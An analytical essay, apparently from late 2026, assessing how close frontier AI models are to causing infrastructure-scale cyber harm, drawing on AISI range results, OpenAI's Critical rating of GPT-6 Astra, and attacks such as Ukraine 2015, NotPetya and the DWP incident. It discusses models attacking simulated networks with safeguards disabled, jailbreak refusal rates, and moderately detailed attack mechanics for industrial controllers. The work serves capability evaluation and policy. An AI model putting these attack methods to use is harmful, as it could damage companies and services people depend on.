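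Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI saw Mythos Preview's results still improving near the token limit and expected it to get further with a larger budget.

A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier version, but with so few attempts, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which no model had done before.

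Results can change between versions of one model, and a developer may keep training a model after the tests. A rating used to apply a threshold is therefore strictly valid only for the version that the testers had.

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences, such as The Last Ones, would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It planned harder ranges with monitoring and active response.

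### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives two main differences from The Last Ones. Zero Energy's network has stronger security controls. AISI also planted a route through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy, so a model could solve Zero Energy only if the builders had overlooked something.

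The range took five months to build with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK government's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helped review the architecture. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary relayed by Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

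Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the design in the most detail. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks each have their own Active Directory forest. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, so controlling one does not automatically give control of the next. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) runs automatically.

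A model starts on a computer with common security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. Its goal is to take control of the Windows machines in the research part by recovering the hash of the chief administrator's password, the scrambled form in which Windows stores it. The model receives no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
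|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, the figure in many headlines, including Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). A typical run took nearly three times as long.

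These results are much less noisy than those from The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real rate under these conditions is probably higher. The perfect score also means that Zero Energy can no longer rank models by whether they succeed, though for now it can still rank them by time and cost.

How the models succeeded is arguably more important than how often. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes models that formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model cannot get through Zero Energy by recognising a familiar puzzle, as it may do on a public capture-the-flag task.

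### How far Zero Energy resembles a defended company

The most awkward caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to take over the outward-facing machines first. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, says this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login details. In the next version, AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test starts from outside and inside separately. Until then, the result shows what a model can do once it has a foothold in the network, but not whether it could get one.

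The network also had no security team to investigate alerts, lock accounts or disconnect machines, so its endpoint protection worked by itself. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a competent team quite some time to respond. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an article from the news desk of the IT company KBY Technologies, reports AISI's statement that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

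Two gaps in the hardening also favoured the attacker. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. This probably made credentials easier to steal. The machines' patches also dated from before September 2026, so they were over two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The models had no internet access to look up newer flaws, which limits the advantage, but a network with old patches is not strictly a hardened target.

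In some ways the range was harder to attack than a real network. It had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten machines and stale accounts that real intruders rely on. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services that most companies use for logins and security tools, which removed some defences as well as some openings. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Mathur describes the range as weakly defended, but confuses it with The Last Ones.

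The test had a narrow goal, and the run ended once the AI recovered an administrator's password hash, which proved it controlled the research machines. A thief would still have to find the valuable research and get it out unnoticed, and a saboteur would have to know which systems the company can't work without.

AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. These safeguards will offer less protection once models this capable can be openly downloaded, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Haigh expects comparable downloadable models during 2027, citing AISI's finding that such models trail the best by four to six months.

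Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings a floor because a bigger budget, better agent software or a human guide could each improve on them. That is right for this network with nobody watching, but a model could do much worse against a defended one.

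### OpenAI's decision that Astra is Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The announcement quotes both of the framework's conditions but doesn't state which one Astra met. However, it paraphrases the verdict as Astra being able to find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", which clearly refers to the exploit condition. The published evidence also suggests that Astra met that condition.

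The perfect score on ExploitBench counts for little here, because the condition concerns zero-days and the benchmark supplies known flaws. The two zero-days that Astra found in V8 during the benchmark count for more. The best evidence comes from assessments led by human experts. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built a complete exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. These chains go further than the browser exploit in Irregular's test, where the sandbox was off.

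Whether this meets the condition depends on the requirement that the exploits work in "many" critical systems. OpenAI's post describes one browser, one operating system and a browser component, and Irregular's findings add a database and a phone. These might well count as many, since each product is widely used. The case looks weaker as a proportion, because Astra failed most of FrontierCyber's Medium and Hard challenges and all of its Elite ones. Known flaws were also enough to solve some of the 86 challenges it completed, so these do not amount to 86 zero-days.

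The condition also requires the model to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's paraphrase is weaker, because a model that no one guides at each step may still have an expert who picks the target, sets up the tools and suggests another approach when it gets stuck. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts contributed, but the zero-days that Astra found during automated benchmarks are some evidence that it needs little help. The condition also mentions exploits "of all severity levels", but nearly all the examples in OpenAI's post are severe, and OpenAI doesn't discuss the rest. This is probably the least worrying gap, since a model that can take over a whole computer through a browser is unlikely to struggle with lesser flaws.

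OpenAI's September post offered no evidence on the condition about whole attacks, because it described no attempt to take over a network given only a high-level goal. Among the tests from around the time of release, Irregular's CyScenarioBench came closest to testing this condition, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Zero Energy later filled much of the gap. Anews reports that AISI's researchers said their findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models met OpenAI's Critical threshold. The evidence for novelty is good, because the models invented techniques on a network with no planned route. The evidence for the high-level goal is also fairly good, because AISI named the password hash it wanted and left the planning to the model. The evidence is weaker for "end-to-end", because the start was misconfigured, and for "hardened", because the patches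 were old, protections were missing and there were no defenders. A strict reader could reasonably wait for the next version of the range before accepting that a model had met this condition.

None of this makes the rating a mistake. The exploit condition alone was enough for OpenAI to assign it, the evidence for that condition was strong except in breadth, and underrating the model risked serious consequences. Still, no published test behind the decision involved a utility, an industrial controller or a company with a working security team.

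The table lists what the tests in this section leave out and how close any of them comes.

| Left out | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| A security team that notices the attack and responds | Zero Energy's automatic endpoint protection, with nobody behind it |
| A break-in from outside, followed by the takeover of a hardened network | Zero Energy was meant to include this, but the router mistake let the models skip the first part |
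| Staying hidden for weeks or months | GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, where being noticed had no consequences |
| Linked attacks on several organisations | The three forests in Zero Energy, all belonging to one company |
| Industrial equipment and the knowledge to misuse it | None of these tests; AISI has the separate range Cooling Tower |
| Damage to a service that people depend on | None; success means a flag, a working exploit or control of a simulated network |
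| A human attacker working with the model | OpenAI's expert-led assessments of Astra, which did not compare people with and without its help |

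## What turns an intrusion into infrastructure-scale harm

An attacker can cause harm at the scale of the thresholds through a long campaign or through a single intrusion at an organisation that many others rely on. These require very different skills, so an assessor who considers only one may misjudge a model.

### What counts as a campaign

Security companies sometimes call a batch of similar scam emails a "campaign". Harknett and Smeets (2020), in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, define the term more strictly. They define a cyber operation as a series of coordinated actions against a computer or network with an operational objective, such as stealing a set of designs. A campaign is a series of coordinated operations over time whose cumulative outcome leads to strategic advantage, meaning a shift in the distribution of power in the attacker's favour. In their example, a state steals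 missile-defence designs from contractors in several countries. Each theft yields only part of the designs, but together they may save the state years of development.

Harknett and Smeets write about rivalry between states. An AI threshold also has to cover criminals, who want money, so it makes sense to replace "strategic advantage" with any larger aim that the linked attacks serve. Cardon (2026), who writes about military operations, describes operational art as arranging tactical actions in time, space and purpose to achieve strategic aims. This suggests a workable test, in which attacks count as linked only if somebody arranged them to achieve more together than they would separately.

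Suppose a ransomware gang attacks fifty unrelated firms in a year, locking their files and demanding payment. On this test the attacks are fifty separate intrusions, even though the people, tools and motive are the same, because each would pay just as well without the others. They would become a campaign if the gang used one victim's network to reach the next, or timed the attacks so that the country ran short of people to repair the damage.

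Deciding whether intrusions form one campaign is harder when several groups are involved. Harknett and Smeets allow separate groups with different targets and methods to belong to one campaign, and they don't require tight coordination. Spreading false information needs little coordination, while stealing intellectual property for years needs an organisation that can turn the stolen files into something useful. But two groups that serve the same government's interests are not part of the same campaign unless somebody arranged it, and outsiders often can't tell whether anyone did.

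It is also hard to say how long a campaign lasts. Harknett and Smeets cite Moonlight Maze, a set of break-ins at US government networks in the 1990s, as a particularly long campaign, because researchers later connected it to a group that was still active two decades later. This looks more like several campaigns by one group, since it is hard to name a single aim shared by the first and latest thefts.

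The definition also says nothing about damage, and a lone intrusion can cost more than a ten-year campaign.

### Three routes to very large harm

An intrusion can cause very large harm in three ways. It can damage or stop a physical process, such as a power supply or a production line (depth). It can affect many victims at once (breadth). Or it can disrupt a chokepoint, which is one organisation or product that many others depend on, so that the failure spreads.

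If attackers hit V victims, and each victim loses D and has K dependents who lose S apiece, the total loss is V × (D + K × S). Depth raises D, and also S if the process is a public service. Breadth raises V, and a chokepoint raises K. A billion-dollar loss could come from one factory losing $1 billion, a thousand firms losing $1 million each, or one firm losing $100 million while its 9,000 customers lose $100,000 each.

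Real attacks mix the three, and what the attacker has to be good at depends heavily on the mix.

### Ukraine, December 2015

The clearest case of depth is the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cut off electricity. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power at three regional distributors in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for up to several hours. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services. SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity firms, reconstructed the attack from public information in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

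The attackers first emailed office staff Word and Excel files that asked them to enable macros, small programs inside a document. Once enabled, the macros installed remote-control malware. SANS and E-ISAC observed no exploit code in the incident. The attackers then stole passwords and moved through the office networks as though they were employees. The connections from the offices to the control networks apparently required only a password, so stolen passwords worked there too.

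The attackers had had access for more than six months when they struck. In that time they had to learn three distribution management systems, the software operators use to monitor and switch a local grid. They also wrote malicious firmware, the built-in software of a device, for the converters that pass commands to substations, where the grid steps voltage down and routes power. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

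On the day, the attackers took over the operators' workstations and used the ordinary control screens to open circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. The true number was probably higher, since one of the three companies alone reported 30. Most of their other actions prolonged the outage. They disabled the converters to prevent anyone from closing the breakers remotely, and they wiped computers. At one or more of the companies, they rescheduled the backup power supplies so that the utility's own buildings lost power. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, though SANS and E-ISAC think they more likely did this to frustrate customers trying to ask about the outage.

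SANS and E-ISAC stress that neither the remote-control malware nor the wiping program contained the components needed to cause the blackout, which came from people operating the control system directly. They considered the attackers' strongest capability to be their long reconnaissance and synchronised strike on several sites, rather than any tool.

The companies restored power the same day by switching to manual operation, but the damage to their control systems lasted longer. The affected sites were still running under constraints more than two months later, according to a press account of the US government's report, carried by NDTV. Even so, SANS and E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low, though its effect on the companies themselves was probably high or critical.

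### What the blackout cost

The loss from a power outage can be roughly estimated as load × duration × value. The load is the power customers would otherwise have drawn, and the value is what each undelivered megawatt-hour is worth to them. Economists call this the value of lost load, and it is far above the price of electricity because customers without power lose work, food and heating.

Assuming a load of one kilowatt per customer gives a total of 225 megawatts. That assumption is generous for Ukraine, where the average home draws well under half a kilowatt, but the total is at least plausible for an outage of this kind because it is close to the load lost in a second attack a year later. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported then that an outage in and around Kyiv had cut off 144.9 megawatts at one company and 58 at another, about 203 in total, and that normal operation resumed after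 an hour.

SANS quotes a timeline from one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, in which 80,000 customers lost power at about 15:30 and all had it back by 18:56, less than three and a half hours later. Some outages elsewhere lasted up to six hours, so assuming six hours for every customer is again an overestimate.

A 2013 London Economics study for the British authorities valued lost electricity at about £17,000 (roughly $25,000) per megawatt-hour for homes and small firms on a winter weekday. Ukraine is much poorer, so this figure probably overstates the loss there too.

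A generous estimate of the undelivered electricity is 225 MW × 6 h = 1,350 MWh, which comes to about $34 million at $25,000 per MWh. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at only 73 MWh.

| Estimate | Undelivered electricity | Loss at $25,000 per MWh | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, ministry's figure | 73 MWh | $1.8 million | 0.2% |
| 2015, generous assumptions | 1,350 MWh | $34 million | 3.4% |
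| 2016, stated load for one hour | 203 MWh | $5.1 million | 0.5% |

The calculation leaves out the cost of replacing equipment and rebuilding computers. Even if that had come to $50 million, an invented figure that is probably too high, the total would be less than a tenth of a billion dollars.

To reach $1 billion at the same value per MWh, the attackers would have had to keep 40,000 MWh from customers, by cutting off the same customers for more than seven days or about 6.7 million customers for six hours. A week without power in December would do more harm per hour than one evening, so the outage needed for the same customers might be somewhat shorter than seven days, but still much longer than six hours.

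An attack can disrupt critical infrastructure serving a quarter of a million homes and businesses and still cause far less than a billion dollars of damage. A test of whether a model could help repeat the 2015 attack would be informative about attacks on grids, but passing it would not show that the model can cause a billion dollars of damage. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, required both an attack on critical infrastructure and at least $500 million of damage. The 2015 attack, the best-known attack on a power grid, would have fallen far short of that amount, even using the generous estimate and adding the invented $50 million for repairs.

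### NotPetya

The reverse happened in June 2017 with NotPetya, malware that was disguised as ransomware but left most victims no way to recover their files. Tom Bossert, who was the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed to *Wired* an official estimate of about $10 billion in damage. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

The attackers first broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that a large share of companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates, which the victims installed themselves. The antivirus company ESET found tampered updates going back to mid-April, so the attackers had access for about ten weeks before they released the malware.

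From there the malware spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, using code leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also collected passwords from each infected machine and tried them on the next, which let it reach patched machines too. At many companies, it spread from a single office in Ukraine to the worldwide network. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild nearly all of its computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. Merck, an American drug maker, claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

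NotPetya combined a chokepoint with breadth. It began with one well-chosen intrusion, and the malware then spread to thousands of other victims without anyone directing it. It still fits the definition of a campaign, because the attackers arranged for the attacks to happen together and most of the harm depended on that. But they coordinated the attacks only once, when they designed the malware, so a tester who counts how many targets a model can manage at a time would miss this kind of attack.

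The NotPetya attackers needed no knowledge of industrial equipment, because factories and ports stopped when the office computers they depended on stopped. But the attackers gave up control over the damage, which spread far beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia, and they could hardly have predicted the total. An attacker who wants a particular service to fail on a particular day needs much more precision.

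### Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, handles about 15 billion transactions a year, passing claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 a ransomware group got in with a stolen login for a remote-access page. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the page did not require a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. The intruders moved through the network and copied data, then released the ransomware nine days after they got in.

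Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and clinics went weeks without their usual payments. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, lent providers billions of dollars to keep them going, and put its own 2024 costs at about $3.1 billion, which excludes the providers' losses. Ransomware groups carry out each stage of this attack every week, but far fewer people and organizations depend on most of their victims.

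The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest car maker, combined depth with a chokepoint. Reuters' *UK government was hacked in October* (2025) reports that it shut down production for five weeks. Suppliers that made parts only for this company had no other customers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body with roots in the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over some 5,000 organisations. Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025) reports that the national statistics office attributed a fall in the UK economy partly to the attack.

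As far as is publicly known, the attackers did not touch the machinery. The company shut its systems down to contain the intrusion, and a modern car plant can't run for long without the computers that order parts and track vehicles. Little is public about how the attackers got in, so any list of the skills they used is partly a guess.

Attacks on two other British companies show how much the harm depends on the victim. In the same year, Marks & Spencer suspended online orders for six weeks, and Co-op, a supermarket chain, put its damage at £206 million. Both incidents were expensive, but neither cost close to £1 billion. Shoppers could go to another shop, but a supplier of Land Rover parts could not easily find another buyer.

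### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions looks like a far more important chokepoint than any of these companies. It serves around 20 million people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and Pensions* reports that 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and that the department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion.

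At about 9 p.m. on Thursday, 26 November 2026, the DWP took its online services down after detecting suspicious activity. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack. *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department described it as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. The Universal Credit platform came back on Wednesday, 2 December, though people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person.

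The Department for Work and Pensions has not said who did it, how, or how far they got. Its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* reports that there is currently no evidence of customer data loss and that the investigation is still open.

The role of AI is also unsettled. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham first told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, then later in the same answer said that the government was confirming it. Downing Street used the weaker wording that day. Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions that the government's assessment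 is not a completed forensic finding.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But it said that these attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that their only advantages over ordinary attacks were speed, low cost and the ability to keep trying. If the DWP attack was one of them, it is better evidence that AI makes ordinary intrusion cheaper than that it makes a new kind of attack possible.

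The department shut down the online services itself. In LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, the Prime Minister calls the shutdown a well-rehearsed plan and a precaution. Trevor Dearing of Illumio, a company that sells network security, told Infosecurity Magazine that disconnecting everything is the only safe choice for defenders who don't know which systems an intruder has reached. An attacker may therefore be able to take a national service offline for days without completing the intrusion.

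The outage spread to organisations that depend on the DWP. Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026) cites a statement by Northern Ireland's Department for Communities that online benefit services there, which run on the same systems, were also down. The article is a weak source that names the wrong prime minister. In Scotland, the Highland Council suspended its own access to several DWP systems.

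The harm was still limited because the payments continued. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, said that the department clears them several days in advance. It also kept its phone lines open, added 600 staff to run them and promised to backdate delayed claims. Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. The £1.3 billion a day that flows through the system would not have been the loss even if payments had stopped, since most of the money would presumably have arrived late. Late payments can still do serious damage to people with no savings. They can do the same to businesses, as the hospitals that relied on Change Healthcare found.

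### Why OT knowledge, persistence and coordination matter

The table sets out the skills that each attack needed, as far as the public record allows.

| Case | Main route | OT knowledge | Persistence | Multi-target coordination | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Depth | Operating three control systems; writing device firmware | Over six months | Three companies within 30 minutes | Deceptive emails, password theft, lateral movement |
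| NotPetya, 2017 | Chokepoint, then breadth | None | About ten weeks at the software maker | Built into the malware | Tampering with updates; writing malware that spreads by itself |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Chokepoint | None | Nine days | None | Use of a stolen login, lateral movement, data theft, ransomware |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Chokepoint and depth | None known | Not public | None | Largely not public |
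| DWP, 2026 | Possible chokepoint | None known | Not public | None known | Not public |

To see what the three middle columns contribute, we can take each skill away from the attackers in Ukraine. Without OT knowledge, they would have controlled the office networks of three power companies and could have wiped many computers, but the breakers would have stayed closed and the power would have stayed on. Causing the outage took fairly modest OT knowledge, since they used the operators' own screens. Hampering the recovery took more, because they had to know which small device at a substation carried the commands and how to break it.

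Persistence gave the attackers time to study the three control systems, find the backup power supplies, and write and test firmware, though more of it would not have improved the intrusion itself. SANS divides an industrial attack into two stages, the intrusion and the attack on the process, and the attackers spent most of the six months preparing the second. An attacker who has access but does not plan to act soon needs persistence even more. One example is Volt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China and accuse of hiding in American infrastructure for years.

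Without coordination, the attackers could still have blacked out one company's customers, but that attack would have warned the other two companies, which could have closed the remote connections within hours. Striking all three within 30 minutes left them no time to do so. The attackers who hit some thirty Polish energy sites on one day in December 2025 evidently saw the same advantage.

All three skills together produced an outage that cost customers about $34 million even on generous assumptions, not counting repairs. Causing thirty times that loss would have required hitting many more targets at once, or doing damage that the utilities could not repair in a day. The Ukrainian operators could still run their grid by hand, which shortened the outage more than anything the attackers did lengthened it. To defeat that fallback, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes weeks to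 replace, which requires much deeper process knowledge than opening a breaker. The three skills are probably the bottlenecks for an attacker who takes this route, and an AI that only sped up the office intrusion would add little.

### The chokepoint objection

A critic can reply that attackers don't need to understand a physical process, stay hidden for months or manage several targets to do this much damage. The attack on Change Healthcare cost UnitedHealth about three times the billion-dollar figure in SB 53 and in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the attackers used a stolen password and a standard method over nine days. If the threshold is an amount of money, a model that can take over an ordinary company network may already have the technical skill to cross it, and the distinction between an intrusion and infrastructure-scale harm looks much less useful.

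Physical services can be disrupted in the same way. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the fuel for the US East Coast, shut its own pipeline for several days after ransomware reached its office computers. The attackers never had to send a command to a pump or valve. Pylas reports that British meat suppliers found their fridges warming overnight after hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use.

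The objection grows stronger as intrusions get cheaper, because an attacker can hit a chokepoint without knowing which victim it is. If one organisation in 5,000 is a chokepoint whose failure would cost over $1 billion, and attackers choose victims at random, the chance of hitting at least one in n successful intrusions is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. That is about 18% for 1,000 intrusions and 86% for 10,000. The ratio is invented, but the pattern holds for any small ratio. If AI lets criminals attempt ten times as many ordinary intrusions, billion-dollar accidents become more common even though no single attack is more skilful. OpenAI's High level, which concerns bottlenecks to *scaling* operations, makes good sense for this reason.

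An attacker who chose targets deliberately would do better than chance. Companies advertise how many customers they serve, and regulators publish lists of dominant suppliers, so an attacker can find candidates mostly by reading. Knowing which of them would fail badly is harder, and attackers can rarely learn it in advance. Before the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, a list of British chokepoints would surely have put the DWP above a car maker. Yet that attack did far more measurable damage to the economy, because the DWP could keep its most important function running and the car maker could not.

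SB 53's definition also refers to property, while most of the cost of the Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover attacks was lost business and recovery work. A developer could therefore argue that neither attack would have met the definition, but that would be a poor reason to consider a model safe.

The objection holds for thresholds of around a billion dollars, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as hundreds of billions. The Change Healthcare attack would have to be about 65 times as costly to reach $200 billion, and even NotPetya would have to be twenty times as costly. The biggest chokepoint failure of recent years was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. An attacker who destroyed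 the data on those machines would have done much more damage, but CrowdStrike stopped the spread within hours by withdrawing the update. To cause hundreds of billions in losses, an attacker would probably have to bring down several chokepoints together and keep them down while experts worked to restore them. That would take coordination and persistence, even without an attack on industrial controllers.

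## Knowledge of industrial control systems

An attacker who targets industrial controllers needs knowledge that an office intrusion doesn't require. Someone who controls a water company's email, accounts and passwords still has to find out which machine treats the water, how to send that machine a command, and what the command would do to the water.

### The two stages of an industrial attack

Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee set out the usual model of these attacks in a 2015 paper for SANS. They adapted Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", a list of the steps an intruder must complete to succeed, into an industrial version with two stages.

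Stage 1 is an intrusion. The attacker researches the target, gets in, sets up remote control of the captured machines, and explores the network. The attacker looks there for diagrams of the network, controller settings, operating manuals and control engineers' logins, to learn how the plant works and how to reach its controls.

Stage 2 is the attack on the physical process. Assante and Lee divide it into development, validation and the attack itself. During development, the attacker builds something suited to this particular plant. During validation, the attacker tests it on similar equipment, because a rehearsal on the real plant would alert its operators. The final attack often includes supporting actions, such as falsifying what operators see on their screens so that they respond late or wrongly. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 went through all three phases.

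Attackers can't reuse much of their Stage 2 work at other plants. A command that stops a pump at one waterworks may change a chemical dose at another with the same model of controller. Stage 1 skills carry over much better, because most companies run their offices on the same few products. If a plant has left a controller open to the internet, an attacker can skip most of Stage 1.

### Sending a command and knowing its effect

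A controller stores its settings as numbers in slots called registers. Modbus, an old and very common industrial protocol, has no login in its basic form, so anyone who can connect to a controller can usually read its registers or write new numbers into them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports a count of automated Modbus traffic by the security company Cato Networks. Between September and November 2025, more than 235,000 requests to read registers reached 14,426 addresses in 70 countries, and all the attempts to write came from a single machine.

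Suppose an attacker writes the number 650 into register 40. Modbus doesn't indicate whether that is a temperature of 65.0 degrees, a pump speed or a bottle count. The plant's engineers keep that information in their own files, so the attacker has to steal the files or guess. Even with the files, the attacker needs process knowledge to predict what 65 degrees will do. It might spoil a batch or wreck a machine. A safety system might also stop the line in an orderly way, or a second controller might correct the temperature within a minute.

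Some AI agents are already good at using industrial protocols. Alias Robotics reports that the agent it sells solved 32 of 34 tasks and came sixth in a 2025 capture-the-flag contest on industrial systems. The industrial security company Dragos ran the contest, which used several protocols and controllers from several manufacturers. But a player can usually win a flag by getting the equipment to respond, without knowing what would break it.

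### Ruined compressors and a failed weapon

An incident from the second quarter of 2026 shows how process knowledge can make an intrusion more damaging. An intruder got into the refrigeration controls of an Israeli food producer, switched certain valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones. Profero, the security company that handled the response, blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it links to the Iranian state.

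Help Net Security argues that sending the commands was easy and that the scarce skill was refrigeration engineering, meaning knowing which valve positions would flood a compressor and that flooding would destroy it. The damage alone doesn't prove that the intruder knew this, since opening valves at random might have done the same. But in manual mode the controller could not correct the valves, and the intruder also changed the central controller's login to lock the operators out, which looks more like a plan than an accident.

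ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, did no damage. A logic error in the check meant to confirm that it has reached the right kind of target makes it delete itself. Darktrace, a security company that analysed it, thinks a working version could have done real damage by raising the chlorine level and pushing flow and pressure to the maximum. That seems generous, because the function meant to do this only adds a block of text to a settings file, and the support for industrial protocols is incomplete. Only the part that spreads the malware on USB sticks works.

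Help Net Security oversimplifies when it attributes the whole difference between the two cases to knowledge of the process. ZionSiphon's developers had a rough idea of what would harm a waterworks, but a faulty check and unfinished protocol code stopped them. Current models are good at repairing code, so AI help would probably have got ZionSiphon past its first failure. It's less clear that the intruder at the food plant would have learned from a model which valves to open. A repaired ZionSiphon would also have faced the alarms and automatic shut-offs that waterworks use to control chlorine, and nothing in the published account suggests that its developers had planned for them.

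Few attackers seem to have much process knowledge. The food plant incident was one of roughly forty in a quarterly roundup by the security company Kaspersky, most of them ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. Kaspersky's researchers described many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The sabotage software fast16, which dates from 2005 and quietly corrupts the results of engineering simulations, is at the other extreme. According to Symantec, one of its mechanisms acts only in simulations at densities that occur in a nuclear weapon. Its makers must have understood weapon design, which hardly anybody outside a few governments does.

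### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial site, is the best-known AI test of this kind. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish it. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections before it needed any industrial skill, so AISI warned that the result did not show it to be bad at attacking operational technology.

In May a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same version finished The Last Ones, the 32-step company range, in 6 of 10. If the steps within each range were equally hard and one failure ended a run, the failure rate per step would be about 16% on Cooling Tower and 1.6% on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower's steps are evidently much harder or much larger. But AISI does not break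 down the May result by step, so the extra difficulty could lie in the IT sections that had stopped the earlier version.

A finished run shows that a model can reach a simulated industrial system and complete the attack there without help, on an undefended network. Whether this required process knowledge depends on how the simulated plant responds to a wrong command. If any stop command that gets through counts as success, the last steps test only protocol skill. If the model has to choose a harmful command from many harmless ones, and a safety system can block it, they test process knowledge as well. AISI's two posts don't describe the industrial steps in enough detail to show which is the case.

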